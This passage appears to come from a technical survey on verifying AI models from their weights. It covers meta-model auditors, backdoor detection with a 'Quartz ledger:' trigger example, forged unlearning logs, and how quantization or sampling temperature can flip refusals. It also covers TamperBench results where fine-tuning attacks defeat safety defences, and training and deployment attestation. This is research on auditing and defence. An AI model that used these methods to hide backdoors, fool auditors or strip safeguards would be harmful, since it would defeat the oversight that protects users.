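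Opus's arithmetic was often good. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, because each update multiplies the initial value of a stored average by 0.9 and the averages were near 0.9³, or 0.729. In a satellite-image classifier with 99.6% accuracy, it correctly found that a "dark green" feature favoured output 4. That output means trees, but Opus concluded that the network classified animals and that output 4 was "frog".

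Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. But both studies suggest that claims about numbers and connections are more reliable than claims about what they mean or where they came from.

### What an answer is worth as evidence

An answer from a meta-model is a detector's output, however detailed it sounds. Its value depends on how much more often the meta-model gives that answer when it is true than when it is false:

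odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | true) / P(answer | false).

Opus answered "English" for every network, so the ratio is 1 and its answer provides no information about the network. For the Weight Oracle, the ratio is 94% divided by 20%, or 4.7. If 1% of models have a backdoor, a positive result raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 4.5%. Both figures apply only to models like those in the tests.

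Stated confidence can't reliably replace measured error rates. On the Atari games, Opus was on average 71% confident when right and 23% when wrong. But on the first set of control tasks, it was about 82% confident in its wrong answers, and on the satellite classifier it was 70% confident that the images showed animals.

A meta-model's answer is stronger evidence if it includes a claim that the auditor can check independently. In one of Ahmed's tests, Opus argued that a network recognised cats and dogs from their heads. Its reason was that the evidence for a class declined steadily from the top row of the image to the bottom, but Opus had looked at 10 of the 78 hidden units. Ahmed computed the average over all 78 and found that the evidence peaked in the second row.

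A model can also give a correct verdict with an unconfirmed reason. In the sycophancy experiment, Opus named the attention head that it thought mattered most, and Kundu tested whether that head attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. The heads Opus named from weights alone failed this test all six times, while those it named when it could see attention patterns passed all six times. The failures don't refute Opus's claims, which were about what the heads copy rather than what they attend to.

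### From an explanation to a certificate

A meta-model could contribute to a certificate if a reliable checker verified its explanation, because the auditor then wouldn't need to trust the meta-model. Compact proofs already use explanations this way. A poor explanation of a network lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee, but it can't make the guarantee false.

To explain an update completely, the meta-model would have to supply a program E that predicts the new model's output f′(x). The checker would then have to prove that

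|f′(x) − E(x)| ≤ δ for every input x in a region D,

and that E itself is safe on D. In the earlier example with two ReLU units, the update raised one weight from 1 to 1.1. A complete explanation is that the output falls by 0.1(x − 1) when x is above 1, and that nothing else changes between −1 and 2. A verifier can prove this by checking the two sides of x = 1 separately.

Suppose the update also added a few units that change the output only on an interval of width 0.000003. The claim about inputs above 1 could still be true, and a thousand random tests would miss the extra change 99.9% of the time. The verifier would find it, but only by covering every input that is unaffected according to the explanation.

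Suppose a meta-model reports that an update makes a language model talk about basketball when the prompt contains a certain code, and changes nothing else. An auditor can test the first claim with a few prompts. The second claim means that the old and new models are equivalent on every prompt without the code, and equivalence verifiers can't handle networks as large as language models. The theorems on undetectable backdoors also limit any efficient combination of meta-model and checker.

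The second claim is also almost certainly false if taken literally, because fine-tuning usually shifts the probabilities of many tokens slightly, even on unrelated prompts. The auditor wants to know that no other change matters, so somebody has to define which changes matter.

An explanation of ΔW can account for every changed weight and still leave out some of the change's effects. Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B removes one direction in two layers, which fully describes the change to the weights. But Takehi and colleagues found that this mathematics fix also tripled the model's score on a test of following instructions.

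A developer could make the claim easier to prove by keeping the update as a separate adapter and using a simple program to attach it only when the prompt meets a stated condition. The base model would run unchanged on all other prompts, so nobody would need to analyse the adapter's effect on them. As with an output filter, though, an auditor can't confirm from the two weight files that this program is running.

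## Properties that depend on training history or deployment

With unlimited computing power, an auditor could work out from the weights how a model responds to every prompt, but still couldn't always tell which data the developer trained it on or which instructions and tools a company will give it when deploying it. Claims about those facts need evidence from outside the two weight files.

### Why weights cannot prove unlearning

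Under privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, people can ask developers to delete their data. Machine unlearning means trying to remove that data's influence from a model already trained on it. Retraining from scratch without the data is slow, so faster methods adjust the existing weights to resemble those that retraining would have produced.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can verify unlearning from the weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Each training step averages the updates from a small batch of examples, and two batches can have the same average. For example, a model might have a single weight w, which it outputs for every input, and each step might move w halfway towards the average of the batch's target values. If w starts at 0, a batch with the targets 1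 and 5 moves it to 1.5, and so does a batch with 2 and 4. If the person who supplied the 5 asks for its removal, the developer can leave the model unchanged and falsely claim that the batch was 2 and 4, since the weight would be the same either way.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that if two datasets come from the same distribution, the chance that a batch from one can produce nearly the same update as a batch from the other approaches 100% as the batches grow. In practice, they forge a batch by drawing many random batches from the remaining data and keeping the one whose update is closest to the original.

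It is easier to show that a developer used a record in training than to show that it didn't. If a model recites a long private letter word for word, its developer almost certainly trained it on a copy.

A developer could also hand over a training log, which lists the batch used at each step and the weights before and after that step. The auditor repeats each step and accepts the log if the recomputed weights are close enough to the logged ones. But the developer can forge the log by replacing only the batches that contained the record and leaving all the logged weights unchanged.

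Later work suggests that an auditor with the log can usually catch such forgeries, because they leave larger errors than honest recomputation does. Honest recomputation leaves small errors because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of error on networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. In 32-bit arithmetic on the same GPU, the honest errors were at most about 10⁻⁶. Forging a whole batch left errors at least 10,000 times larger.

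The gap was narrower in bfloat16, a 16-bit format used to speed up training. When only one example in a batch of 100 had to be replaced, the forgery's error was sometimes no larger than the honest noise. The auditor also needs to know what hardware the developer used. In one test, recomputing a run on the same GPU gave identical weights, while a different GPU gave errors of about 10⁻⁶. An auditor who used the different GPU and set the limit at 10⁻⁸ would have rejected an honest developer.

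Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would require the auditor to use the original hardware, software and random seeds and accept no error. They proved that existing forging methods can't meet this standard. The batches in the one-weight example meet it, but exact matches are much harder to find for real networks. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact match made of valid training examples may be computationally infeasible even for simple linear models. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that under certain conditions a randomly drawn example will almost never closely imitate a given update. But a dishonest developer can search for one instead of drawing at random, so rarity alone doesn't rule out a forgery.

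All these replies assume that the auditor has the log, so they don't make unlearning verifiable from the weights alone.

Whether a model can still produce a record is a behavioural property, so the weights determine it. This is separate from whether the model was trained on the record, because a model trained on it may never repeat it, and a model that never saw it may piece it together from other documents. Someone who withdrew consent has reason to care about the training history, while a regulator worried about weapons cares mainly about what the model can produce.

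Even the behavioural claim must specify what the prompt may contain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that had not learned about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper with the answer.

### The same weights in different deployments

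The software that runs a model can change how the model behaves without changing its weights. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and scores "Sorry" higher by 5. A server that always picks the highest score will always refuse. If the server samples at a temperature of 1, the model says "Sure" 0.7% of the time. A temperature of 2, which halves the scores before sampling, raises this to 7.6%.

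Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on the numerical precision the server uses. Suppose a harmful request sets two internal values, a and b, to 1, and the model refuses whenever 1.4a − 1.2b is positive. The result is 0.2, so the model refuses. If the server rounds both weights to 1 to save memory, a practice called quantization, the result is 0 and the model answers. Real quantization is less crude, but Casper and colleagues list it among the changes known to impair safety.

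A sufficiently broad certificate could cover many of these differences. The auditor can certify the rounded weights separately. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and any text that a tool returns are part of the input, so a proof that covers every input up to the maximum length covers them too. If the proof also holds for any tokens the server picks, it covers every sampling rule. But no such proof can cover what people do with the output.

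*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, mainly argues that whether an output is harmful can depend on context the model doesn't have. The text of a phishing email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which is never given to the model. A marketer and a criminal can send the model the same request, so no choice of weights can make it help one and refuse the other, and it could stop phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.

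Someone who wants to spread disinformation can similarly ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners. Their view fits older engineering practice. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

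Cullen O'Keefe replied in *ai safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures do make sense at the model level. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse and accept a few exceptions. These include sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and the output of memorised copyrighted text.

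A model's inability to do something can also hold across every deployment. If no prompt can get a model to design a working pathogen, no system prompt or sampling rule will change that. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such limits would do little to prevent bioterrorism, because the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. That argument weakens as models get better at helping with the laboratory work.

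### Resistance to later fine-tuning

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further. A claim that its safeguards will survive is about every set of weights W′ that an attacker can reach from the published weights W:

for every W′ reachable within a given budget, the model with weights W′ still refuses harmful requests or has lost the ability to help with them.

The budget is essential because an attacker with unlimited data and computing power could replace every weight. Once the auditor fixes the budget and the attacker's data, W determines whether the claim is true. But a proof about the outputs of W doesn't establish the claim, because each W′ is a different network. A certified region of weight space supports claims about many networks, but only for developers who choose to stay inside it, and an attacker has no reason to stay there.

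A single successful attack disproves the claim that a model resists tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences built in. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. At least one attack raised the average rating above 0.74 on every model.

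Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Some models trained on data with whole scientific fields removed resist thousands of steps, but an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

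These tests can show that a defence fails, but passing them doesn't certify it, because a model that withstood all nine attacks might still fail against a tenth.

### Evidence about training

To certify a property that depends on training history, the developer has to collect evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with a hash of the batch. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change the record later without being detected. The software also replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared training step gives the recorded result. If it replayed 1% of updates, it would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, but only a 1% chance of catching a false update if there were just one.

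An auditor with the published weights and this record can check whether the developer trained on a particular text, which can't be determined from the weights alone. The check relies on hashes, so a reworded copy of the text would not match. It also assumes that the developer can't forge or copy the obfuscated program that signs the entries.

A trusted execution environment puts more of the trust in hardware. It isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and signs a statement of which program is running. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) use Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs with this feature to link a model's weights to the data and program that produced them. They assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware or extracts its keys through side channels, such as the timing of its operations.

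Many machines can run protected computation only on the main processor, which is often impractical for full-scale training (*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, 2026). The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead fine-tunes at full speed on ordinary hardware and commits to hashes of the intermediate states. The client can later have sampled parts of the computation repeated inside a protected processor.

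Cryptographic proofs of training need no special hardware, but they cost far more. Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves every step of training an image network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reduces the work by proving only adapter updates. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, skip the training steps altogether. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. These are the reported costs:

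| Evidence | Scale | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record (Liu and Sharma) | 100 million to 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Protected hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Large language models | Under 11% overhead for common operations |
| Proof of all training steps (Kaizen) | 10 million weights | 882 s per step |
| Proof of adapter training (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Rank 8, 2,048 tokens | 17 s per step |
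| Proof of one evaluation (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion weights, 512 tokens | 131 s, plus a one-off commitment |

At these rates, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 102 days with Kaizen and 47 hours for the adapter. The adapter's final proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in 0.2 seconds. The figure for 13 billion weights is an estimate, because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the times.

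A proof of training also makes forging harder. These proof systems typically work with exact integers, so a developer can't pass off a forged batch's error as hardware noise. A developer who can choose the batches freely may still look for an exact match. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two published forging methods. But even a perfect proof that a new model never used a record doesn't show that the developer deleted the old model.

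None of this evidence shows that the model behaves well. If the declared data includes the "Quartz ledger:" examples, an honest training record is valid even though the backdoor works. An auditor who can read the data may notice the phrase, but a zero-knowledge proof is designed to keep the data private. The evaluation proof covers only the texts that the auditor chose, so it can miss a trigger just as ordinary testing can. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers, which may behave differently from the version that users get.

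### Evidence about lineage

Weights often reveal which base model a network came from. Networks that start from different random weights almost never end up with their hidden units in the same order, so if a suspect model's units match the base model's one for one, the two almost certainly share an origin. Casper and colleagues mention researchers who reconstructed family trees of models from weights alone, and others who built statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently.

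A developer may try to disguise a model's origin. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues) addresses this by combining the weight changes with information from probe inputs to test whether the model's knowledge changed consistently with its weights. The paper reports reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models, including in adversarial tests. The auditor needs no training records but must run the models. The test is a detector of ancestry and reveals little about what the fine-tuning added, since the "Quartz ledger:" model and a harmless fine-tune can have the same parent.

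### Evidence about the running system

An operator can commit to a specific deployment by publishing hashes of the weight file and the software, along with the numerical format, system prompt, tools and sampling rule. Users also need to know that the server is running that configuration. The hardware described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a remote user can check against the published version. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the whole check takes about 1.2 seconds on one setup with a protected processor and GPU.

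A measurement taken at launch doesn't cover a system prompt that the server downloads later, unless the measured software checks that prompt. Chantasantitam and colleagues can also attest individual chat sessions. In either case, the signature shows which system is running, but evidence that it is safe has to come from elsewhere.

Evidence about deployment can sometimes be simple. If a filter deletes a password from every answer, the auditor only has to verify a short program, and attestation can show that the server is running it. This guarantee doesn't cover copies of the weights run elsewhere, and the model could still reveal the password by spelling it backwards.
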